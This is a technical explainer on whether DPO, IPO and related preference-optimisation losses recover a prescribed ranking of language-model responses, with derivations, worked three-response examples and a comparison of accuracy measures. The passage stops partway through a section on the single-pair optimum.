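# Do DPO and related preference objectives recover a prescribed ranking of responses?

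## Preference data, policies, and the DPO and IPO losses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on many thousands of comparisons. For each comparison, a rater reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fine-tune a model on good example responses. They then train a second network, the reward model, to score responses roughly as the raters would, and finally use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO keeps the first stage and replaces the other two with a single loss function on the comparisons. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a similar method with a different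 loss function.

People often describe DPO and IPO as making better responses more probable than worse ones. To check whether this is accurate, we need some notation to state exactly what the two losses optimize.

### Prompts, responses and policies

A prompt $x$ is the text that a model receives, such as a question or a forum post to summarise, and a response $y$ is a complete text that the model might return. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability that depends on all the text so far. The probability of a whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model is therefore a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, which the literature calls a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Whole responses have very small probabilities, so papers use their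 logarithms. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio.

The DPO and IPO losses use two policies. The policy being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed. The reference model is normally the model produced by the first stage of fine-tuning, and training starts from a copy of it. When that model was not available for a dataset, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a substitute on the preferred responses alone.

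Most of the theory concerns tabular policies, which can set the probability of every response freely. The standard construction, used in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), fixes one prompt, lists $K$ candidate responses, and gives each response $i$ its own adjustable number $\theta_i$. The probability of response $i$ is then $e^{\theta_i}$ divided by the sum of all the $e^{\theta_j}$. A real network can't set each probability freely, because the same weights produce the probabilities of all responses to all prompts. The exact optima below are for tabular policies.

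### Labelled pairs and preference probabilities

A labelled pair consists of a prompt, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. One of the datasets that Rafailov and colleagues used, from the AI company Anthropic, contains 170,000 dialogues. Each ends with two responses and a label for the one that a person preferred.

Each preference label reflects an underlying probability. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define $p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)$ as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. Datasets seldom record this probability because most use a single rater per pair or publish only the majority verdict, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. A pair on which raters split 51 to 49 then looks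 the same as one on which they split 99 to 1.

For $K$ candidate responses, the preference probabilities form a $K \times K$ matrix $P$, where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that response $i$ beats response $j$. Since $P_{ij} + P_{ji} = 1$, the diagonal entries are one half. Analyses usually assume that the two responses in each pair shown to raters are drawn independently from a sampling distribution $\mu$ over responses. Averaging row $i$ of $P$ with weights $\mu$ gives the Borda score of response $i$, which is its average probability of beating a response drawn from $\mu$.

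Here is a small invented case with three responses, A, B and C, which $\mu$ samples equally often.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.656 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.344 |

### The Bradley–Terry model

Nothing so far requires the entries of $P$ to come from an underlying score. The Bradley–Terry model adds that assumption. It gives each response a reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the preference probability depend on the difference between two rewards:

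$$p^*(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds that $y$ beats $y'$. The table above fits the model with rewards of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ for A, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for B and 0 for C. These rewards give odds of two to one that A beats B, two to one that B beats C, and four to one that A beats C.

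According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. The Elo system for rating chess players is closely related.

Only reward differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. For 100 responses, an unrestricted preference matrix has 4,950 independent entries, while Bradley–Terry has 99 free parameters. Bradley–Terry requires the odds of $i$ over $j$, times the odds of $j$ over $k$, to equal the odds of $i$ over $k$, a condition that Hamilton and colleagues trace to work by I. J. Good in 1955. The table meets this condition because the odds of A over B and of B over C are both 2, and the odds of A over C are 4. If A beat C only 60% of the time, at odds of 1.5, the model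 could not represent these preferences, even though majorities would still rank the responses A, B, C.

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, tested whether real preferences meet the condition, using 372 taste comparisons among four versions of a food product. He found no reason to doubt the model (a chi-square statistic of about 2 on two degrees of freedom) and reported that it usually fitted well in food and consumer testing. The exceptions often involved an item with a characteristic the others lacked. These results are only weak evidence that the model fits preferences between language model responses, since two responses to an open question can differ in length, tone, accuracy and many other ways at once.

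### The reward objective and its optimum

Suppose the reward function is known. The last stage of RLHF looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

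The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and a policy trained only to maximize reward may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

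This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The probability of a response under $\pi^*$ is its reference probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and rearranging gives $\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer.

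Suppose the reference model in the example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, the multipliers are 4, 2 and 1, the products are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.2, and $Z$ is 2.4. The optimal policy gives A 0.50, B 0.42 and C 0.08. Halving $\beta$ squares the multipliers and shifts more probability to A, making the probabilities 0.69, 0.29 and 0.03.

The calculation is simple arithmetic with three responses, but for real text $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write, and nobody can compute it. The formula was known well before DPO, but this sum made it hard to use.

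### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that comparisons make the troublesome constant disappear.

1. Take the logarithm of the optimal policy:
$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x).$$

2. Solve for the reward:
$$r(x,y) = \beta\,u^*(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x), \qquad u^*(x,y) = \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$
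The log-ratio $u^*$ measures how far the optimal policy raises or lowers a response's probability relative to the reference model.

3. Subtract the reward of one response from that of another response to the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same in both rewards and cancels here:
$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\big[u^*(x,y_w) - u^*(x,y_l)\big].$$

4. Insert this difference into the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is now a formula in two policies, with no reward function and no $Z(x)$:
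$$p^*(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[u^*(x,y_w) - u^*(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

5. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and fit it by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the average negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the observed labels:
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$
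Here $u_\theta$ is the same log-ratio as $u^*$, with $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$.

The implicit reward of a response is $\beta\,u_\theta(x,y)$, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of its trained probability divided by its reference probability. For the optimal policy in the example, with $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are 0.51, −0.18 and −0.88. Adding $\log 2.4 \approx 0.88$ to each recovers the original rewards of 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

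Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy, so that constant can be left out. Under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent in this sense to the implicit reward of some policy, so the change of variables excludes none of the preferences that Bradley–Terry can describe. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the policy is tabular, the comparisons cover all the responses, and the preference probabilities are known exactly, then the minimiser of the DPO loss is the RLHF optimum $\pi^*$. The minimiser of a loss when the preference probabilities are known exactly is called a population optimum.

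Each gradient step on a labelled pair pushes $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ up and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ down. The step is weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_l$ and $\hat r_w$ are the implicit rewards of the loser and the winner. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has the same loss, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and the same weight, $\beta/2$. The weight then falls for pairs whose implicit rewards come to agree with the label and rises for pairs where they disagree.

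### The IPO objective and its loss

Azar and colleagues distrusted the Bradley–Terry step, mainly because near-unanimous preferences demand enormous reward differences, which can overwhelm the KL penalty. Their alternative puts the preference probability itself where the reward used to be:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\big[p^*(y \succ y'\mid x)\big] \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

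The policy should produce responses that tend to beat a draw from the comparison pool, and $\tau$ does the job that $\beta$ does in DPO. (Chen, He and colleagues write $1/\tau$ as $\beta$, so in their paper a larger value means a weaker pull.) Since the expected preference for a response is its Borda score, this is the earlier objective with the Borda score as the reward, and the same algebra gives the optimum:

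$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p^*(y\succ\mu\mid x)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $p^*(y\succ\mu\mid x)$ is the Borda score and the sign $\propto$ means "up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". In the example, $\tau = 0.25$ yields 0.48 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.09 for C. Nothing in this optimum relies on Bradley–Terry. Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, so the exponents of two responses can never differ by more than $1/\tau$, whereas Bradley–Terry rewards have no upper limit.

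Azar and colleagues present IPO as one member of a family of objectives, each of which applies a non-decreasing function $\Psi$ to the preference probability before averaging. IPO uses the identity function, hence the name. When Bradley–Terry holds, the log-odds function gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO, because the average log-odds of a response against the pool is then its reward minus a constant.

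Turning the objective into a loss on labelled pairs takes another trick. Write the log-ratio gap between two responses as

$$h_\theta(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

At the IPO optimum this gap equals the difference between the two Borda scores, divided by $\tau$. One could train the policy by least squares toward that value if the Borda scores were known. Azar and colleagues prove that a single label, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, can stand in for the difference in Borda scores. The substitution changes the expected loss only by a constant, provided that both responses are independent draws from $\mu$. Every labelled pair then counts twice. With the winner first, the target for the gap is $1/\tau$, and with the loser first it is 0. The average of the two squared errors is, up to a constant,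 one squared error around the midpoint:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(h_\theta(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Every pair has the same target, however strong the preference, but the optimal gap still depends on preference strength because labels disagree. If a share $p$ of the labels on an isolated pair favours $y$, those labels pull the gap toward $1/(2\tau)$, the rest pull it toward $-1/(2\tau)$, and the optimal gap is $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. For A against B, with $p = 2/3$, that is $0.167/\tau$. When C is also in the pool, the optimal gap between A and B shrinks slightly to $0.156/\tau$, the difference in their Borda scores, because three responses have only two independent gaps with which to fit three comparisons.

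Azar and colleagues show that, for tabular policies, the IPO loss has exactly one minimiser if $\mu$ and the reference model give positive probability to the same responses. The condition is needed because, if raters only compare A with B, the loss fixes the ratio of A's probability to B's but does not determine the probability of C. The DPO loss has the same weakness.

### How the two losses differ in shape

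For a single labelled pair, both losses depend on the policy only through the gap $h$ between winner and loser. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this to group them with the classical losses of binary classification. DPO applies the logistic loss to the gap, and IPO applies the squared loss. The table gives the value and slope of each loss for $\beta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, for which IPO's target gap is 1.

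| Gap $h$ | DPO loss | DPO slope | IPO loss | IPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | −0.73 | 4 | −4 |
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.13 | −0.12 | 1 | +2 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 9 | +6 |

A negative slope means that training widens the gap. With a single label, DPO's slope approaches zero as the gap grows but stays negative, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. IPO's slope, also with a single label, changes sign at the target, so training narrows the gap once it exceeds the target. When labels on a pair conflict, DPO's loss also has its minimum at a finite gap. If two thirds of the labels are for A over B, the opposing slopes balance where $\beta h = \log 2$.

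The contrast is slight near the start of training. Tang and colleagues expand the losses around $h = 0$ and find that the smooth ones all behave like a squared loss near that point, with different effective strengths. By their formula, the logistic loss has half the effective strength of the squared loss at the same $\beta$ (in their notation, IPO's $\beta$ is $2\tau$). They also compared the losses on a summarisation task, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. The variants reached similar peak win rates at similar distances from the reference model, but the squared loss did best with $\beta$ near 1 and most of the others with $\beta$ nearer 10. This suggests that, at least for win rates, the choice of loss matters less than tuning its strength. Win rates measure the quality of the responses a model generates, not how it orders a given pair.

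We also compare two other methods. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies a hinge loss to the raw log-probabilities, which falls to zero once the winner leads by a set margin, and replaces the KL penalty with an ordinary likelihood term. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) keeps DPO's logistic loss but drops the reference model. It uses the average log-probability per token as the reward and requires the winner to lead by a margin.

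The DPO and IPO losses, by contrast, depend on a response's probability only through its ratio to the reference probability. A deployed model generates text from $\pi_\theta$ alone. Rafailov and colleagues write that the DPO update "increases the relative log probability of preferred to dispreferred responses", which gives the direction of change but not the final probabilities. In the three-response example, the final probabilities were in the right order, A, B, C, although the reference model had put B first. Does the order of the learned probabilities match the order of the rewards in general?

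## What recovering a ranking can mean

The optimal policy does not always rank responses by reward. Suppose three responses to one prompt, D, E and F, have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference model ranks them in the reverse order, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With $\beta = 1$, the multipliers $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these and normalising gives the optimal policy, in which D has a probability of about 0.34, E 0.38 and F 0.28. The second-best response is the most probable, even though the preferences fit Bradley–Terry, the policy is tabular and the optimisation is exact.

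| | D | E | F | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | D, E, F |
| Reference probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | F, E, D |
| Trained probability, $\beta = 2$ | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | F, E, D |
| Trained probability, $\beta = 1$ | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | E, D, F |
| Trained probability, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 | D, E, F |
| Trained ÷ reference, $\beta = 2$ | 1.99 | 1.21 | 0.73 | D, E, F |
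| Trained ÷ reference, $\beta = 1$ | 3.43 | 1.26 | 0.46 | D, E, F |
| Trained ÷ reference, $\beta = 0.5$ | 6.60 | 0.89 | 0.12 | D, E, F |

### The probability order and the ratio order

The probability order sorts responses by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, their probability under the trained policy. The ratio order sorts them by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is the same as sorting by implicit reward. In the table, the ratio order is right at every $\beta$, while the probability order is reversed at $\beta = 2$, partly right at $\beta = 1$ and fully right at $\beta = 0.5$.

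*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) treats DPO as a voting rule that turns a starting distribution and a set of votes into a new distribution. This resembles Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the votes as evidence. On this reading, the ratio order ranks responses by how strongly the evidence favours them, and the probability order ranks them by the resulting belief. The two orders can disagree, just as a common illness can remain the more likely diagnosis after a positive test for a rare disease. They always agree when the reference model gives every response the same probability.

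A result about the order of implicit rewards can easily be worded as if it were about the order of probabilities. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, train on ranked lists with a family of losses built on DPO's implicit reward. According to the abstract, the method preserves "the underlying preference ordering at convergence". Their theorem shows that the implicit reward never reverses the target order, whatever the value of $\beta$, but that the probabilities are certain to keep that order only if $\beta$ is small enough to overcome the reference model's errors. For D, E and F under DPO, the same algebra gives an upper limit on $\beta$ of about 0.91.

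IPO can also order responses differently by probability than by ratio to the reference policy, but its ratio order follows Borda scores instead of rewards. If raters compare D, E and F equally often, the Borda scores are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30, and IPO with $\tau = 0.25$ produces probabilities of 0.29, 0.38 and 0.34. F, the worst response, has a higher probability than D, the best, although the ratio order is again D, E, F.

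### Accuracy on labelled pairs

Real datasets seldom contain a full ranking, so researchers usually count labelled pairs. Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs for which

$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \ge \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

This tests the probability order. Reward accuracy, the usual score for reward models, tests the ratio order when the reward is DPO's implicit one:

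$$u_\theta(x, y_w) > u_\theta(x, y_l),$$

where $u_\theta$ is the log-ratio of trained to reference probability, as in the DPO loss.

Conventions for scoring ties vary. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), which measures reward accuracy on pairs unseen in training, gives ties half credit. Under that rule, a DPO policy starts at exactly 50% reward accuracy, because every implicit reward is zero before the first update. Its ranking accuracy starts equal to the reference model's.

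If the labels for all three pairs of D, E and F come from majority verdicts, the optimal policy has a reward accuracy of 100% at each $\beta$ in the table. Its ranking accuracy is 0% at $\beta = 2$, 67% at $\beta = 1$ and 100% at $\beta = 0.5$.

The two measures are similar in form, and papers sometimes merge them. *AMaPO* (2025) defines ranking accuracy correctly, but then states that, for most DPO-style methods, the margin between transformed log-probabilities is positive exactly when the winner is more probable. The transformations are increasing functions, as the paper argues, but DPO applies a different one to each response because it subtracts that response's own reference log-probability. With $\beta = 1$, for example, the margin of D over E is +1 even though D is less probable.

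Contextual preference accuracy is a third measure, from Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. It tests the ratio order too, but over the whole population of comparisons instead of a finite list of labels. Let $\eta$ be the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $f$ be the implicit reward of $y$ minus that of $y'$. The measure is

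$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\eta\,\mathbf{1}\{f>0\} + (1-\eta)\,\mathbf{1}\{f<0\} + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{f=0\}\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A policy earns credit on a pair when training has moved the ratio of the two probabilities toward the response that raters prefer.

Because raters disagree, the highest possible value is the average of $\max(\eta, 1-\eta)$, which is usually below one. Raters choose D over E and E over F 73% of the time, and D over F 88% of the time. If the three pairs come up equally often, a policy with a perfect ratio order scores 0.78. The same ceiling applies to ranking accuracy and reward accuracy when each label comes from a single rater, since 27% of the labels on D and E will have E as the winner. An accuracy of 78% can therefore mean a perfect order or a mediocre one, depending on how the labels were made.

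Wills and colleagues acknowledge that a correct ratio order, which is what they measure, does not imply a correct probability order, and that both responses in a pair can lose probability while their ratio moves the right way. The second happens in the table at $\beta = 0.5$, where E falls from 0.30 to 0.27 and F from 0.60 to 0.07.

All of these measures also depend on which pairs people labelled. Suppose the dataset compares D with F and E with F, but never D with E. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy has a ranking accuracy of 100%, because D and E are both more probable than F, but its most probable response is the wrong one. Agreement on labelled pairs is weaker than recovering either order. The gap is large in practice, because a dataset holds only a few of the responses a model could write to each prompt.

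### Which order should count

The best argument for the ratio order is that it is the only order DPO was meant to recover. DPO's derivation recovers reward differences from log-ratios, and the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near the reference model. By that standard, the policy that puts E first at $\beta = 1$ is the correct solution. The order of D and E also barely affects the objective here. A policy that gave both of them a probability of 0.36 would fall short of the maximum by less than 0.001.

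The probability of an exact text also may not be something that should reflect its quality. A good answer may have many equally good phrasings, each improbable, while a stock reply has only one. Dividing by the reference probability removes much of this effect, so the implicit reward is the more natural choice for scoring responses.

But people sample responses from the policy rather than from its ratio to the reference model. In 100 responses from the $\beta = 1$ policy, E will appear about 38 times and D about 34 times, even though D's probability has grown by a larger factor since training began. For this reason, Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more practically important of the two measures, though they don't recommend it as a measure of model quality. Meng and colleagues similarly object that the quantity DPO trains differs from the one used in generation. On DPO's training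 data, they found that almost half of the pairs with the right order of implicit rewards had the wrong order of average log-probabilities.

Both positions seem reasonable for their own purposes. But the common claim that DPO makes better responses more probable than worse ones is about the probability order. A correct ratio order supports that claim only if the reference model's errors are small relative to the reward differences divided by $\beta$.

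### Response length

With real text, length interferes with both orders. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks roughly exponentially as the response gets longer. Suppose each token of a 20-token response has probability 0.5, and each token of a 40-token response has probability 0.6. The short response has a probability of about one in a million. The long one is about 700 times less probable, even though each of its tokens is more probable. Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses tend to be longer, so length alone can lower ranking accuracy.

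The usual remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, which is equivalent to comparing the geometric means of the token probabilities. In the example these are 0.5 and 0.6, so the ranking reverses. Chen and colleagues report ranking accuracy with and without this normalisation, but they warn that the normalised version may mean little in practice because there is no clear way to sample from a length-normalised likelihood. This is a serious drawback, since the probability order matters mainly because users receive samples.

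Averaging does not make the score independent of length either. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between average log-probability and length on held-out responses. It was 0.34 for SimPO, their length-normalised method, 0.59 for DPO, and 0.82 for SimPO without the normalisation. These correlations are all positive, so with averaging, longer responses tend to score higher. Part of this effect probably does not come from preference training, because the starting model had a correlation close to SimPO's. Later tokens may be easier to predict because more text precedes them.

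The ratio order avoids some of this, because a long response is improbable under the reference model too, and the division cancels what the two models share. Meng and colleagues describe this as an implicit correction for length. The log of the ratio is still the sum of the changes that training made to each token's log probability, and many small changes can add up to a large one. If training raises every token's probability by 1%, a 100-token response becomes 2.7 times as probable as before and a 300-token response about 20 times. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) warns of this sensitivity to length and to small per-token changes. According to *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025), the implicit reward tends to grow with length, which often leads DPO to favour needlessly long responses.

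Some developers therefore average the log-ratio over tokens inside the loss. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) does this with $\beta = 5$, to stop the reward gap from partly reflecting length. Whether this helps is not settled. When *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) added length normalisation to its variant of DPO, results on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, became significantly worse. The paper attributes this to the normalised loss maximising the average reward per token at the expense of the total.

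Averaging over tokens also changes which log-ratio ranks responses correctly at the optimum. When the population optimum of the averaged loss fits the rewards exactly, the log-ratio *per token* follows the reward, but the total log-ratio is the per-token value times the response's length. For example, a 100-token response with a log-ratio of 0.020 per token has a total of 2, while a worse 200-token response with 0.015 per token has a total of 3, so ranking by the total puts the worse response first.

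### Where the prescribed ranking comes from

Theorists often assume that the prescribed ranking comes from a latent reward, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and ask whether training sorts responses by that reward. Nobody observes such a reward for real raters, so a direct check is possible only in simulations, where the experimenter chooses it. Majority preference can also define the ranking, without assuming a reward. In each pair, the response that more than half of raters prefer should rank higher. Under Bradley–Terry, the two definitions agree because a majority prefers one response to another exactly when its reward is higher. Without that assumption, majority preferences may not form a ranking.

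The third source is a supplied list. Chen and colleagues use one for UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt and preferences annotated by GPT-4. They take the list as given because the best way to merge several raters' rankings is an open research question.

Haldar and colleagues used a reward model's scores to order the supplied list of responses. The responses came from five generators, four Qwen models and one Llama model, which all answered the same prompts. They then discarded every prompt with a tie or with two neighbouring scores less than 0.5 apart, which left 2,279 of 3,854 prompts. Before this filtering, the weakest generator came last on about 80% of prompts. A policy that recovers such a list has learned to agree with one reward model on cases where the scores are well separated. This is a reasonable test of the training method, but weaker evidence about human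 preferences.

### The best response or the whole order

Measures of recovery differ in how much of the ranking a policy must get right. If only the most probable response matters, the test is top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the policy puts the best response first. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, uses this test with four candidates and notes that it is stricter than pairwise accuracy, since a single response ranked above the best one is enough to fail. Exact match, which Chen and colleagues use for lists, is stricter still because it requires every position to be right. Rank correlations give partial credit. Kendall's $\tau$ (unrelated to IPO's $\tau$) is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, and Spearman's $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

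At $\beta = 1$ the order E, D, F has a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.33 and a Spearman's $\rho$ of 0.5, and it fails both top-1 and exact match. The order D, F, E would put the best response first but have the same two correlations, so correlations alone cannot distinguish these policies.

The measures can also rank trained models differently. Haldar and colleagues compared four ranked-list methods on Qwen2.5-7B, sorting the candidates by average log-probability per token. An extension of DPO to ranked lists had the highest top-1 accuracy of the four, 30.5%, but the lowest Spearman correlation, 0.453. The method with the highest correlation, 0.486, had a top-1 accuracy of 28.4%, below the untrained model's 29.3%. That last difference is only about three of the 369 test prompts, too few to conclude that the method harms top-1 accuracy. Still, the result shows that training can clearly improve the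 order as a whole (the untrained model's correlation was 0.439) without improving the top choice. Exact match ranged from 4.3% to 5.1% across the four methods, compared with less than 1% for random guessing.

None of these measures reflects how far apart the responses' probabilities are. At $\beta = 0.9$, just under the limit for D, E and F, the optimal policy scores perfectly on every measure, yet it gives D a probability of 0.379 and E a probability of 0.374. Users would therefore see D, the best response, only slightly more often than at $\beta = 1$, where the order is wrong.

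## How the reference model can keep the wrong order

For D, E and F, the optimal policy had the right order only when $\beta$ was below about 0.91. Every pair that the reference model has in the wrong order puts a similar upper limit on $\beta$. Chen and colleagues give the underlying formula, which depends only on the reference model's two probabilities, the share of raters who prefer the better response, and $\beta$.

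### The optimum for a single pair

Let $y_w$ be the response that most raters prefer, $y_l$ the other one, and $a$ the share of raters who prefer $y_w$. Two logarithms describe how the trained policy and the reference model order the pair:

$$s = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad c = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x).$$

The trained policy has the right order when $s$ is positive. The reference log-ratio $c$ has the worse response in the numerator, so the reference model has the wrong order when $c$ is positive. Training starts at $s = -c$, and the log-ratio gap in the DPO and IPO losses is $h = s + c$.

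Suppose a share $a$ of the labels on this pair name $y_w$ as the winner and the rest name $y_l$. The average DPO loss is then

$$-a\log\sigma\big(\beta(s+c)\big) - (1-a)\log\sigma\big(-\beta(s+c)\big).$$

Its derivative is zero where $\sigma(\beta(s+c)) = a$, which means that $\beta(s+c)$ equals the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. Solving for $s$ and exponentiating gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

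The trained odds are the reference odds times the preference odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. Chen and colleagues show that RLHF leads to the same formula, because under Bradley–Terry the exponential of the reward difference equals the preference odds, $a/(1-a)$. Bradley–Terry also ensures that a tabular policy can satisfy the formula for all pairs at once when there are more than two responses.

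The better response ends up more probable exactly when

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} > \beta c, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad a > \sigma(\beta c).$$

If $a$ is below $\sigma(\beta c)$, the wrong order remains even after perfect training on perfect data. For D and E, the reward difference is 1 and $c$ is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, so $\beta$ must be below $1/1.10 \approx 0.91$ for training to correct the order. The table shows how large a majority the better response needs for other values.

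| Reference log-ratio $c$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 51.2% | 62.2% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 55.0% | 88.1% | over 99.9999% |
| 50 | 62.2% | 99.3% | over 99.9999% |

A reference log-ratio of 20 means that the reference model gives the worse response 485 million times the probability of the better one. Such ratios are ordinary for whole responses, whose log-probabilities are sums over many tokens. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, measured the log-ratio for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a dataset derived from UltraFeedback and found a standard deviation of about 47. Length probably accounts for much of this spread. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs with the largest $c$ in Anthropic's dialogues were substantially longer than the easy pairs.

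### How low the loss must fall

The same quantities show how far training must reduce the loss on a pair before the order changes. For a label that names $y_w$ as the winner, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta(s+c))$, which falls steadily as $s$ rises. At $s=0$, where the two responses are equally probable, it equals $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The policy therefore has the pair in the right order (counting a tie as right) if and only if

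$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

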